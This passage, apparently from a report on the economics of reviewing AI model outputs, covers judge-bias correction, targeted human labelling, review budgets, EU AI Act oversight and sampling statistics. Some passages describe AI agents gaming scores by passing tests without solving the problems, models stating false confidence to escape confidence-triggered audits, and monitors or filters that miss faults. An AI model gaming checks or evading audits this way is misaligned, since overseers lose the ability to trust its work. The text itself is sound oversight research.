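If the judge accepts 55% of all answers, and its rate on the sample is five points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 50%. Like the human labels themselves, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. What remains is random error, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for it, which amounts to:

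variance = p(1 − p) ÷ n + (d − b²) ÷ m

Here p is the judge's acceptance rate, n is the number of items that only the judge labels, m is the number that people label, d is the share of items on which the judge and the person disagree, and b is the judge's bias. With human labels alone, the variance would be 0.25 ÷ m at a true rate of 50%. The correction helps when d is small, because the human labels are then needed only to measure occasional disagreements.

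Suppose the AI judge accepts 20% of the bad answers and rejects 10% of the good ones. It disagrees with people on 15% of items, and its bias is five points. For $1,300, the developer could buy 900 human labels and about 12,700 AI labels, including AI labels for the 900 items that people labeled. Using the human labels to correct the judge's bias would give a typical error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 human labels alone and 5.0 for AI labels alone. Reaching the same accuracy with human labels alone would cost about $1,760, so the correction saves roughly a quarter. If the human labels were expert reviews at $245 each, the AI labels would cost almost nothing by comparison, and the saving would approach 41%.

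A less accurate judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. If it disagrees with people on 25% of items, with its errors evenly split, then the variance d − b² is 0.25, the same as for human labels alone. The judge that scored Banerjee and colleagues' models disagreed with the two human checkers on 22% to 34% of items, so it would have been little use here. The developer can still need fewer human labels by giving the AI labels less weight. In the 25% case, halving their weight would cut the variance by up to a quarter. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a related correction beats human-only evaluation only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true rate.

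The correction works only for the kind of data people sampled. If the developer measures the judge's bias on short English questions and then applies the correction to long medical conversations, the result may be worse than no correction. The method also corrects only the average, so the developer would know that about 50% of answers are acceptable, but not which of the 55% the judge accepted are bad.

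A small sample can also miss a rare but serious error. If the judge approves every answer that recommends a dangerous drug combination, and such answers make up 1% of the total, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the estimated acceptance rate would be only slightly off, but the developer would not know that the judge approves these answers.

The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. The three psychiatrists in the earlier study had incompatible standards, so correcting the same AI judge towards each of them would give three different results. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that AI ratings may replace human ones where the quality being judged is well defined and errors have minor consequences, but that expert ratings remain the standard for safety and mental health. That is sensible, but a developer in those fields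 must still decide which experts' standard to use.

### Sending people the doubtful training labels

A corrected average isn't enough for training data, because the model learns from each label. A developer who can't pay people to check every label has to guess which ones are wrong.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has OpenAI's GPT-4o label the better answer in every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. For each pair, the method subtracts the reward model's score for the answer labeled worse from its score for the answer labeled better. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned. A gap near zero or below suggests that the pair is hard or the label is wrong.

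People label a batch of pairs from the low end of this ranking. The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the AI labels with larger gaps, leaving out many of the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked. Each human label is repeated four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't overwhelm them. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

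Using human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, using human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Assigning the same number of human labels at random raised accuracy much less. The conversation dataset has 161,000 pairs. At $1.30 per pair, having people label about 9,700 of them would cost $12,600, compared with $209,000 for all of them.

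Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough. In another test on the conversations, accuracy reached 87.7% after five rounds of the full method. When the team neither repeated the human labels nor left out the doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. A developer could pay for well-chosen corrections and see almost no benefit if the training procedure gives them too little weight.

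These accuracy figures need a large caveat, because nobody labelled anything new for the experiment. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the full set and reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions. That changed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this because the original labels contain many mistakes, and models trained on the altered labels did score better with an AI judge. But the experiment now partly measures how well one reward model can reproduce another's predictions. It also treats human labels as equally reliable for the hardest pairs and the rest, although people generally agree least on close calls.

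*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses a core of human labels to guide a much larger amount of AI labelling. People check one set of pairs of responses, and the team trains a reward model on another set labelled by AI judges. When the reward model gets a human-checked pair wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar unchecked pairs. AI judges label these using the most similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. The team repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs, fewer than half of them checked by people.

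No one checks labels in the next stage, which covers tens of millions of existing pairs. The team trains a second reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. The system keeps a pair if this model agrees with its existing label and either the AI judges or the best reward model from the earlier stage agrees too. The final dataset has 26 million pairs. Having people check them all at 50 cents each would have cost $13 million.

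Human guidance made a large difference. In a single-round test, filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, the version with human guidance reached 83, compared with about 74 without it.

But the benefit of human labels depended on the help annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Notes on what to look for in each pair increased the gain to 1.1, and search engines and AI models increased it to 3.2. A buyer who pays for human labels but forbids these tools may get little more than an AI judge would provide. A buyer who allows AI models has to make sure that annotators don't simply copy the AI's answer, which Skywork's rules prohibited.

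### When the AI judge is confidently wrong

Both training methods save money by not checking labels that models agree on. They work well if the AI judge is uncertain or inconsistent when it is wrong, but not if it makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose the judge prefers answers that sound certain, even when they are false. The reward model in RLTHF will learn the same preference, so pairs in which the judge chose a confident falsehood over a careful correct answer will have large positive gaps and end up at the top of the ranking, where people barely check the labels. The few pairs in which the judge correctly chose the careful answer will contradict the pattern and end up at the bottom. RLTHF automatically reverses the very lowest labels, so it could turn some of the judge's correct labels into wrong ones.

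As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. For 161,000 pairs, that is at most 161 checks. People would notice if the judge had misunderstood the task, but they would probably miss a narrower fault. If 2% of the top labels were wrong in the same way, they would find about three errors and agree with 98% of the labels, which would look like a good result.

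Skywork has better protection, because one of its two reward models is trained only on human-checked pairs. People who checked a sample from the automatic stage agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept. If that rate held for all 26 million pairs, people would reject the labels on about 3.6 million. Some of those disagreements would be matters of taste. But Skywork's annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, so the reward model trained on their labels has the least information where people's values differ.

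Liu and colleagues explain that training can make a consistent error worse by moving the model towards answers that the reward model overrates, even kinds that were rare in the original data. If a preference for confident falsehoods affected 2% of the labels, it could affect much more than 2% of the finished model's answers.

A developer can look for such errors by having people check a random sample of the labels the models agree on, without showing them the AI's choice. In 300 checks, a fault affecting 2% of those labels would turn up about six times. The checks would cost $390 at $1.30 each, a small addition to the $12,600 for RLTHF's targeted labels. The developer should read the disagreements and look for a common cause, because an agreement rate of 98% would hide the fault. If the checks had to be done by physicians, at $27 each, the same sample would cost $8,100.

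## Dividing a review budget among behaviours

A developer may have to watch a model's medical advice, refusals, code and agent runs at the same time, and few budgets would cover thorough checks of all of them. The simplest way to decide whether to buy a check is to compare its price with the loss it prevents on average. A check pays when

chance of a fault × chance of catching it × loss avoided > price of the check

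Suppose one output in 1,000 has a fault, a reviewer catches 80% of faults, and catching one avoids a loss of $10,000. A check is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $8. The developer should buy a $1.30 label but not a $150 expert review. The expert review would be worth its price only if more than one output in 53 had a fault, or if each fault cost more than $187,500.

The example assumes that the label and the review catch the same share of faults. If the fault is a wrong drug dose and a crowdworker would notice only one in ten, the label is worth $1 and the developer shouldn't buy it either. The developer would then check nothing, even though faults cost it an average of $10 per output, so it may do better to change the product, for example by having the model decline such questions.

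Finding a fault can also avoid a much larger loss than the damage from one output, because the fault might otherwise recur in a hundred later conversations. If the developer can correct the model first, it avoids a loss of $1 million, and the check is worth $800. This favours checking some examples of every behaviour early, while its faults are still unknown.

How long a check should last depends on similar quantities. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a fault and ten to repair it, while a fault that slips through costs someone 600 minutes later. Checking pays only if the share of faulty drafts exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that, the best checking time is

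5 minutes × ln(share of faulty drafts ÷ 0.85%)

The rule gives a check of about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty and less than one minute when 1% are. In both cases 0.85% of drafts get through with a fault, because the reviewer spends less time checking as the model gets better. A more accurate model therefore saves time but doesn't improve the finished work until it is accurate enough to need no checking, whereas making faults quicker to find does improve it.

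The calculation needs the true error rate, and guessing too low loses more time than guessing too high. When more than 8.5% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer who underestimates the rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra missed faults turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no faults.

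### How many judgments each behaviour should get

The threshold doesn't say how to split a fixed budget between behaviours that all deserve some checking. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing samples between groups in 1934. Adjusted for cost, it is:

number of judgments ∝ importance × spread ÷ √(cost per judgment)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Importance is how much it matters to get this behaviour's rate right. Spread is the standard deviation of the verdicts on that behaviour, which measures how much they differ.

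Suppose a developer has $1,100 to review two equally important and equally variable behaviours, one costing $1 per judgment and the other $100. The square roots of the costs are 1 and 10, so the first behaviour should get ten judgments for every one of the second. The budget buys 100 judgments of the first for $100 and 10 of the second for $1,000. If about half the verdicts on each behaviour are "yes", the typical error is 5 percentage points for the first and 16 for the second.

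The behaviour that is more expensive to judge gets a tenth as many judgments but ten times as much money. Many buyers would instead split the money equally, which buys 550 judgments of the cheaper behaviour and five or six of the expensive one, and raises the combined squared error by about two thirds. Buying equal numbers of judgments, about 11 of each, would raise the error by the same amount.

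The square root comes from diminishing returns. One more judgment reduces the squared error by roughly the squared spread divided by the square of the number already bought. If the spread is 1, another judgment of the cheap behaviour costs $1 and reduces the squared error by about 1/100², or 0.0001. Another judgment of the expensive one costs $100 and reduces it by about 1/10², or 0.01, which is also 0.0001 per dollar. Because the reduction per dollar is the same for both, moving money between them can't lower the total squared error.

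The rule is designed for estimating rates, and it assigns few judgments to rare faults unless the developer sets their importance high. No formula supplies that importance, so someone has to decide, for example, how much worse it is to misjudge the model's advice on overdoses than to misjudge its tone.

### Learning the spreads while spending the money

The developer doesn't know the spreads before it has bought any judgments. It could run a pilot, but a small pilot gives unreliable estimates and a large one uses up the budget. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that learns the spreads from the same labels that go into the final estimates.

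The method assumes that an AI has already answered every question cheaply and that human labels will correct its answers, much like the corrections in the previous section. The number of labels a question needs then depends on the spread that remains after making the best use of the AI's answers. A few are enough if those answers closely track what people say, but otherwise the question needs almost as many as it would without AI.

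The method starts with a few human labels for each question and estimates the remaining spread. It then adds a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for questions with fewer labels. The next label goes to the question where it should reduce error most per dollar, and the method updates that question's estimate before choosing again. Without the margin, a question whose first few labels happened to agree would look settled and might get no more.

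In a simulation with 2,000 labels, this allocation was 3.4% worse than the best possible one, while giving every question the same number of labels was 36.4% worse. The method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels.

On real data, the method saved at most 4.5%. The data came from a 68-question survey of over 2,000 people, for which an AI had predicted each person's answers. The remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across the questions. The number of labels needed depends on the spread, which is the square root of this variance, so the hardest question needed only about three times as many labels as the easiest, and equal allocation was already fairly good. On a $500,000 labelling contract, 4.5% is $22,500, which might not cover the staff time needed to set the method up.

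Developers reviewing model behaviour could gain more, because behaviours vary more in cost and importance than survey questions do. When Ye and colleagues constructed cases in which importance, cost and spread all varied, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with equal allocation. But the method estimates only the spreads, so the developer still has to supply the costs and importance, and misjudging the importance would send labels to the wrong behaviours.

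### Why buyers depart from the rule

Some buyers never set a review budget to divide. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for people to verify the resulting changes. Existing staff then have to review the changes in whatever time they have left.

Buyers that have a budget may spend it on what they can count. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in 1991 with an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If effort on one task leaves less for another, a stronger reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has reason to drop what isn't tested. When an employer cares about something it can't measure, a fixed wage may work better than any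 bonus.

A review team with $15,000 can buy about 11,500 labels at $1.30 each or 100 expert reviews at $150 each. If managers evaluate the team by how many judgments it collects, it will buy labels, even where expert reviews would prevent more harm. An annotator paid a fixed amount per label has a similar reason to skip slow work such as opening a cited source.

One remedy in Holmström and Milgrom's analysis is to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could likewise give expert review its own team and budget, so that it doesn't have to compete with labelling on the number of judgments produced.

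Another common departure is to check only outputs that look doubtful. Robert Townsend explained when this works in his 1979 model of costly verification. Suppose a business owes a lender $100, only the owner can see what the business earned, and an audit costs money. Under the contract Townsend derived, an owner who pays the full $100 is not audited. If the owner reports that the business earned less than that, the lender audits it and takes whatever it earned. An owner who earned $150 gains nothing by claiming to have earned $60, because the audit would reveal the other $90.

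A developer does something similar when people review only the outputs that a model marks as uncertain. But the owner must pay $100 to avoid an audit, whereas a model only has to state high confidence, and training may have rewarded it for sounding sure. Townsend also found that random audits can be cheaper than a fixed rule about when to audit. Making some checks random would also help a developer find faults in confident answers.

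The person who decides how much to check may also have less to lose than the institution they work for. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI, or pass it to an AI and check the result. In the paper's illustrative example, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker weighs the effort of checking against their own 14 units, so they may stop checking when the institution would still want more.

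In this model, a small drop in a worker's ability to spot errors can take them from checking carefully to not checking at all. A better AI can have the same effect, and for some workers the institution ends up with worse results than before. This can happen even though nobody in the model is careless or mistaken about the AI's accuracy. An employer whose workers stopped checking might therefore get little from a course on the dangers of trusting AI, and more from giving workers a larger stake in the outcome.

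### Losses that fall on outsiders

Part of the loss from a fault often falls on people who have no say in the review budget. If the developer in the opening example bore only a tenth of the $10,000 loss, it would value a check at 80 cents and wouldn't buy even the $1.30 label. The check would still be worth $8 to everyone combined.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether markets correct this. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to work that earns them a good score without doing what the owner wanted, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Diversion reduces the owner's profit, which gives the owner some reason to care about it. But total diversion across firms also raises the chance of an economy-wide loss. Each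 investor takes that chance as given, because one firm's agents barely change it.

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification. If every firm spends more on it without changing its AI capacity, people aren't necessarily better off. As more of the agents' work becomes useful, wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and offsets some of the reduction in diversion. People can be better off if all firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. So in this model, the case for taking the review budget out of the computing budget is stronger than the case for adding it on top.

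One firm acting alone would bear the full cost of that shift and get little of the benefit, so it would need a rule or agreement that also binds its competitors. The model is of little help in estimating how large the problem is. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion or added risk.

### The argument that checking can't keep up

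Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that unchecked work will grow because automation is getting cheaper faster than verification. Their argument has five premises:

1. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow.
2. The cost of verifying the result equals an expert's wage, multiplied by the time until the outcome becomes clear, divided by the expert's experience. More computing power doesn't reduce it.
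3. Companies use AI wherever it costs less than a person's wage, even where checking costs more than they are willing to pay.
4. Automation removes the junior work through which people gain the experience to check, so fewer capable reviewers replace those who leave.
5. Companies bear only part of the damage from unchecked work.

They conclude that people will be able to verify a shrinking share of what AI does. Measured output will keep rising, but more and more of it will fail to do what anyone wanted. Companies will still hire experts to check the work where failure is expensive for the company itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but elsewhere they will check only samples or nothing.

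The price of AI labels supports the claim about automation, and the threshold at the start of this section explains why companies would leave some work unchecked. The claim about verification costs is more doubtful. It counts the whole time until an outcome becomes clear, on the grounds that whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then. That makes sense for a business strategy that takes five years to fail, but a pharmacist can check a dose without waiting to see whether the patient recovers. Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, are much easier to check than to produce.

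Even ordinary checking limits how much time automation can save. In GDPval, experts took 404 minutes to do a task, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and an expert review took 109 minutes. Lijo calculates that if someone reviews every output, the work can be at most 3.6 times faster, even if every draft is good enough to use. A model that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7.

Longer outputs can also require more checking. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. If a reviewer finds no false claims, a reader can be 80% sure the document is sound only if the reviewer checked at least 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. The longer document needs more checking because it still has only two false claims to find if it is unsound. If it instead had 16, the same proportion as in the shorter document, checking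 six claims would be enough.

Catalini and colleagues cite suggestive evidence on junior workers, a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Any resulting shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to develop, and companies could prevent it by paying juniors to practise on simulated cases, as the paper recommends. The paper also assumes that experts' wages rise faster than their speed at checking, but presents no measurements of either.

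The equations describe a possible mechanism and don't estimate how fast it works. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 447* (2026) that the theory sections seemed "included for the performance of theory" and suspected that AI had written parts of the paper. MIT Sloan's press release, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology", but in the paper experience and better tools both shorten it.

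### Whether AI can make checking cheaper

AI can also reduce the cost of verification, which would undermine the second premise. Catalini and colleagues consider an AI checker whose cost falls as computing power grows. They argue that it would create false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the model it is checking. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that they call this a "tempting shortcut". The concern is serious because AI judges share biases, but it applies mainly when AI replaces human reviewers, and less when it helps them decide where to look.

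*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much this helps. Four models performed six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and checking whether an account balance matched its transactions. Each model worked in three ways. In the first, it only did the task. In the second, it also cited its sources and stated its confidence. In the third, it did all of this and then checked its own answers. Ahuja used half the cases to set a confidence cut-off above which reviewers could skip an answer, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output, and tested the cut-off on the other half.

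| How the model worked | Output that people had to review | Tests that stayed within the error limit | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Also gave sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checked its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

When the models gave sources and confidence, reviewers had a reason to skip some answers, which produced the saving. The models' accuracy did not improve. For 1,000 outputs at $25 per usable judgment, reviewing 49% instead of everything would save about $12,800, and self-checking would save about $1,300 more. Ahuja describes self-checking as the only approach that broke the error limit, but by the counts it did so in just one more test than the approach without it.

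The saving depends on models being more confident when their answers are right. When models summarised real fund documents, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The other tasks mostly used synthetic documents, which were cleaner than real ones.

Halving the share of output that people must review offsets only one doubling of output. Catalini and colleagues would be wrong only if the share kept falling as fast as output grows. Ahuja's figures cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether it does.

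Other methods address the risk of skipping too many expert reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, 2026) presents rules that use a confidence score to decide, one output at a time, whether to consult an expert. The rules keep the share of AI errors that no expert sees below a limit the user chooses, and they make no assumptions about the data. In tests that included screening harmful requests, they needed far fewer expert checks than the alternatives. The limit doesn't account for severity, so a typing mistake counts as much as a dangerous dose. A developer could set a separate limit for each behaviour.

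Using AI to help with review doesn't always save money. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the price of a human label above which auditing with an AI's help costs less than having people check a random sample. If correcting the AI's verdicts leaves as much uncertainty as using the human labels alone, the AI's help saves nothing at any label price. AI checks also cost money to run. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model verify every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to between 2.1 and 3.9 times that of running the agent without checks. That can still be far cheaper than human review, but a developer has to include it when comparing the two.

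A developer can also lower the cost of checking by changing what the model produces. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. If a developer spent ten cents more on having the model lay out its calculation, and this saved three reviewers two minutes each at $75 an hour, the review would cost $7.50 less.

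### Reviewers that check everything or nothing

An AI reviewer with a limited budget also has to decide what to check, and Lijo tested how well one did this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, drafted by another model, containing nine financial figures for three companies. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so nine lookups counted as 27 minutes and were worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

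In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, which varied. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it used either no lookups or all nine. When 2% of briefs had errors, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

A partial check would have been slightly better at the lower error rates. In a separate test, a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because the reviewer was good at picking the suspicious line. At an error rate of 2%, that lookup would save an average of 0.02 × 0.32 × 600, or 3.8 minutes, and take 3. The reviewer had worked out whether a full check was worthwhile but rarely considered a partial one. This lost under a minute per brief at 2% and about four minutes at 5%. A reviewer with the same habit and many behaviours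 to review could leave some of them unchecked.

Giving the reviewer the wrong error rate did much more damage. When 30% of briefs had an error but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. The reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief on checking, but the missed errors added 135. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

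These results come from one model that had its costs written into its instructions, so people or other models may behave differently. The results do fit Huang and colleagues' prediction of abrupt switches. A developer that uses AI reviewers can avoid the problem by setting a minimum number of checks for every behaviour and measuring the error rate itself rather than relying on the drafting model's record.

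Lijo also tested 20 drafts without planted errors. The reviewing model checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting with one model and reviewing with another cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer write the briefs alone. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the developer could have skipped the review. About 67 checked briefs without an error would have been enough to show that the rate was below that threshold.

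### What European law adds

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include employment screening, credit scoring and education. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

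The EU AI Act doesn't set the share of outputs a person must examine. Its closest requirement is that two people separately confirm any match from a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so the company decides how many checks to pay for.

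Fines could make companies bear more of the loss from poor oversight, but a fine punishes a breach of the duty, not each fault a reviewer misses. As Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, companies may put effort into what a regulator can easily inspect, such as written procedures and training records, before they pay for more checks.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that the time spent on human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €25 per judgment, that pays for 200 to 320 judgments, or less than one a day. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a higher Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That estimate covers the added cost of complying with the Act, which also requires risk management, technical documentation and automatic logging,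 so only part of that money would pay for human review.

The oversight duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the obligations that the amending law postponed. These obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

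The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how companies can comply, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding of high-risk systems and argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. For someone setting a review budget, the standards matter more than the new dates, because they could specify how much checking is enough, which would give companies a minimum to budget for. If the standards only require a documented process, a company could comply while its staff examine very few outputs.

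## Measuring how much behaviour people have reviewed

To tell whether people examine enough of what a model produces, an outsider needs to know the coverage, the share of a given kind of model behaviour that people have judged:

coverage = outputs of that kind that people judged ÷ all outputs of that kind

The number of outputs reviewed and the total number must cover the same behaviour, period and model version. A developer that has reviewed 5,000 medical answers has reviewed all of the model's medical answers if the model gave 5,000, but only 0.0005% if it gave a billion. Without the total, the number reviewed roughly indicates what the developer spent on review, but not what share of the behaviour people have seen.

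The numerator counts each reviewed output once, however many people judged it. If three people judge each output, 30,000 judgments cover 10,000 outputs, a third of what the same money would cover with one judge per output.

A single coverage figure for a whole product can also hide a gap. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers in a month, 50,000 of them in Swahili, and people read 100,000 answers, all in English. Coverage is 1% overall but zero for Swahili. A developer therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of behaviour that could fail in its own way.

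People can review only a small share of a popular product's answers. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If ChatGPT gave each of them one answer a week, 10,000 people who each judged ten answers an hour for 40 hours a week would review 4 million, or 1 in 300. If the buyer pays $75 an hour, that would cost $30 million a week, or about $1.6 billion a year, which is more than the roughly $1 billion a year that each major lab reportedly spends on all its human-generated data. Users almost certainly get more than one answer a week on average. At 20 per user, the same 10,000 people would review 1 answer in 6,000.

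### What a clean sample proves

A developer doesn't have to read everything to learn how often a fault occurs. If the fault rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, for example, 300 outputs would all be clean only about 5% of the time. A developer that finds no fault in 300 random outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For larger samples, the limit is about

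3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to the prices of a cheap label, the usable judgment from the earlier example, and an expert review.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | At $1.30 each | At $25 each | At $150 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $390 | $7,500 | $45,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,900 | $75,000 | $450,000 |
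| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $39,000 | $750,000 | $4.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $390,000 | $7.5 million | $45 million |

The rule doesn't use the total number of outputs, so a clean sample of 300,000 gives the same limit on the fault rate whether the model produced 10 million outputs or 10 billion. But the total determines how many faults that limit allows. With 1.2 billion answers a week, a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 12,000 faulty answers a week, and the 300,000 reviews would cover 0.025% of one week's answers. The developer would know the fault was rare but would have seen almost none of the cases in which it harmed someone.

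A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true fault rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, a sample of 300,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no faults. If reviewers find a single fault, the developer can rule out only rates above about 1 in 63,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have needed about 474,000 reviews with no more than one fault. The developer also has to fix the sample size in advance, because otherwise it could keep sampling until the result looked good by chance.

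The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only 80% of faults, the developer needs 375,000 clean reviews instead of 300,000. If generalists notice only one wrong drug dose in ten, it needs 3 million, which would cost $3.9 million at $1.30 each. With reviewers who notice nine in ten, it would need only 333,000, but at $25 each those would cost $8.3 million. The cheaper option works only if generalists have the same one-in-ten chance of noticing each wrong dose. If they can't recognise some wrong doses at all, 3 million clean reviews provide no evidence about how often those occur.

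Reviewers also object to answers that are fine. If they do so once in 1,000 answers, they will raise 300 objections in 300,000 reviews of a faultless model. A developer that counted these objections as faults would estimate a fault rate of 1 in 1,000. Having an expert recheck all 300 at $150 each would cost $45,000.

Random selection should also spread the answers across conversations. Ten answers from one conversation provide less information than ten from ten conversations, because a mistake in the first answer tends to recur in the rest. In the worst case, 300,000 answers from 30,000 conversations provide only as much information as 30,000 independent reviews, which is enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

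A large general sample may also contain very little of the behaviour that matters most. If 1 question in 10,000 is about an overdose, a random sample of 300,000 answers includes about 30 to overdose questions. If all 30 are clean, the fault rate on overdose questions could still be almost 10%. Reviewing 3,000 answers to overdose questions would lower that upper limit to 0.1% if those were all clean too. At $25 each, the reviews would cost $75,000. The developer would first have to find those questions, which in practice means having a model sort the traffic.

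### When a filter chooses what people read

A model can also scan every output for signs of a fault and send the suspicious ones to people. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and the model flags 1 output in 1,000 and catches 90% of the faults. A million outputs then contain ten faults, nine of them among the 1,000 flagged outputs.

| What people read | Outputs per million | Faults among them | Reviews per fault found | Cost per fault at $25 a review |
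|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of everything | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| Flagged outputs | 1,000 | 9 | 111 | $2,800 |
| Unflagged outputs | 999,000 | 1 | 999,000 | $25 million |

Compared with reading a random sample of all answers, finding a fault costs 900 times less among the answers the filter flags and ten times more among the rest. In the ChatGPT example, the filter would flag 1.2 million answers a week. Of the 10,000 reviewers, 3,000 could read all the flagged answers for $9 million and would find 10,800 of the 12,000 faults, if they recognised every one they read. The other 7,000 could read 2.8 million unflagged answers for $21 million and would find about three of the remaining 1,200 faults.

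Few managers would keep paying those 7,000 people, but flagged cases alone can't show how many faults the filter misses. Reviewers could find nine faults in 1,000 flagged cases whether the filter caught every fault in a million outputs or only nine out of 100. To show that fewer than one unflagged output in a million is faulty, the developer would need to review 3 million of them and find no faults, which would cost $75 million at $25 per review.

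There are cheaper ways to estimate the filter's catch rate, and all of them leave something out:

- The developer can run known faults through the filter. If it catches 270 out of 300, the catch rate is 90%, give or take about three percentage points. That applies only to faults somebody has already thought of.
- It can check whether the filter flagged faults that came to light in some other way. If users complained about 20 faulty answers and the filter had flagged 15 of them, the estimate is 75%. Users mostly complain about obvious faults, which a filter also finds more easily, so the true figure is probably lower.
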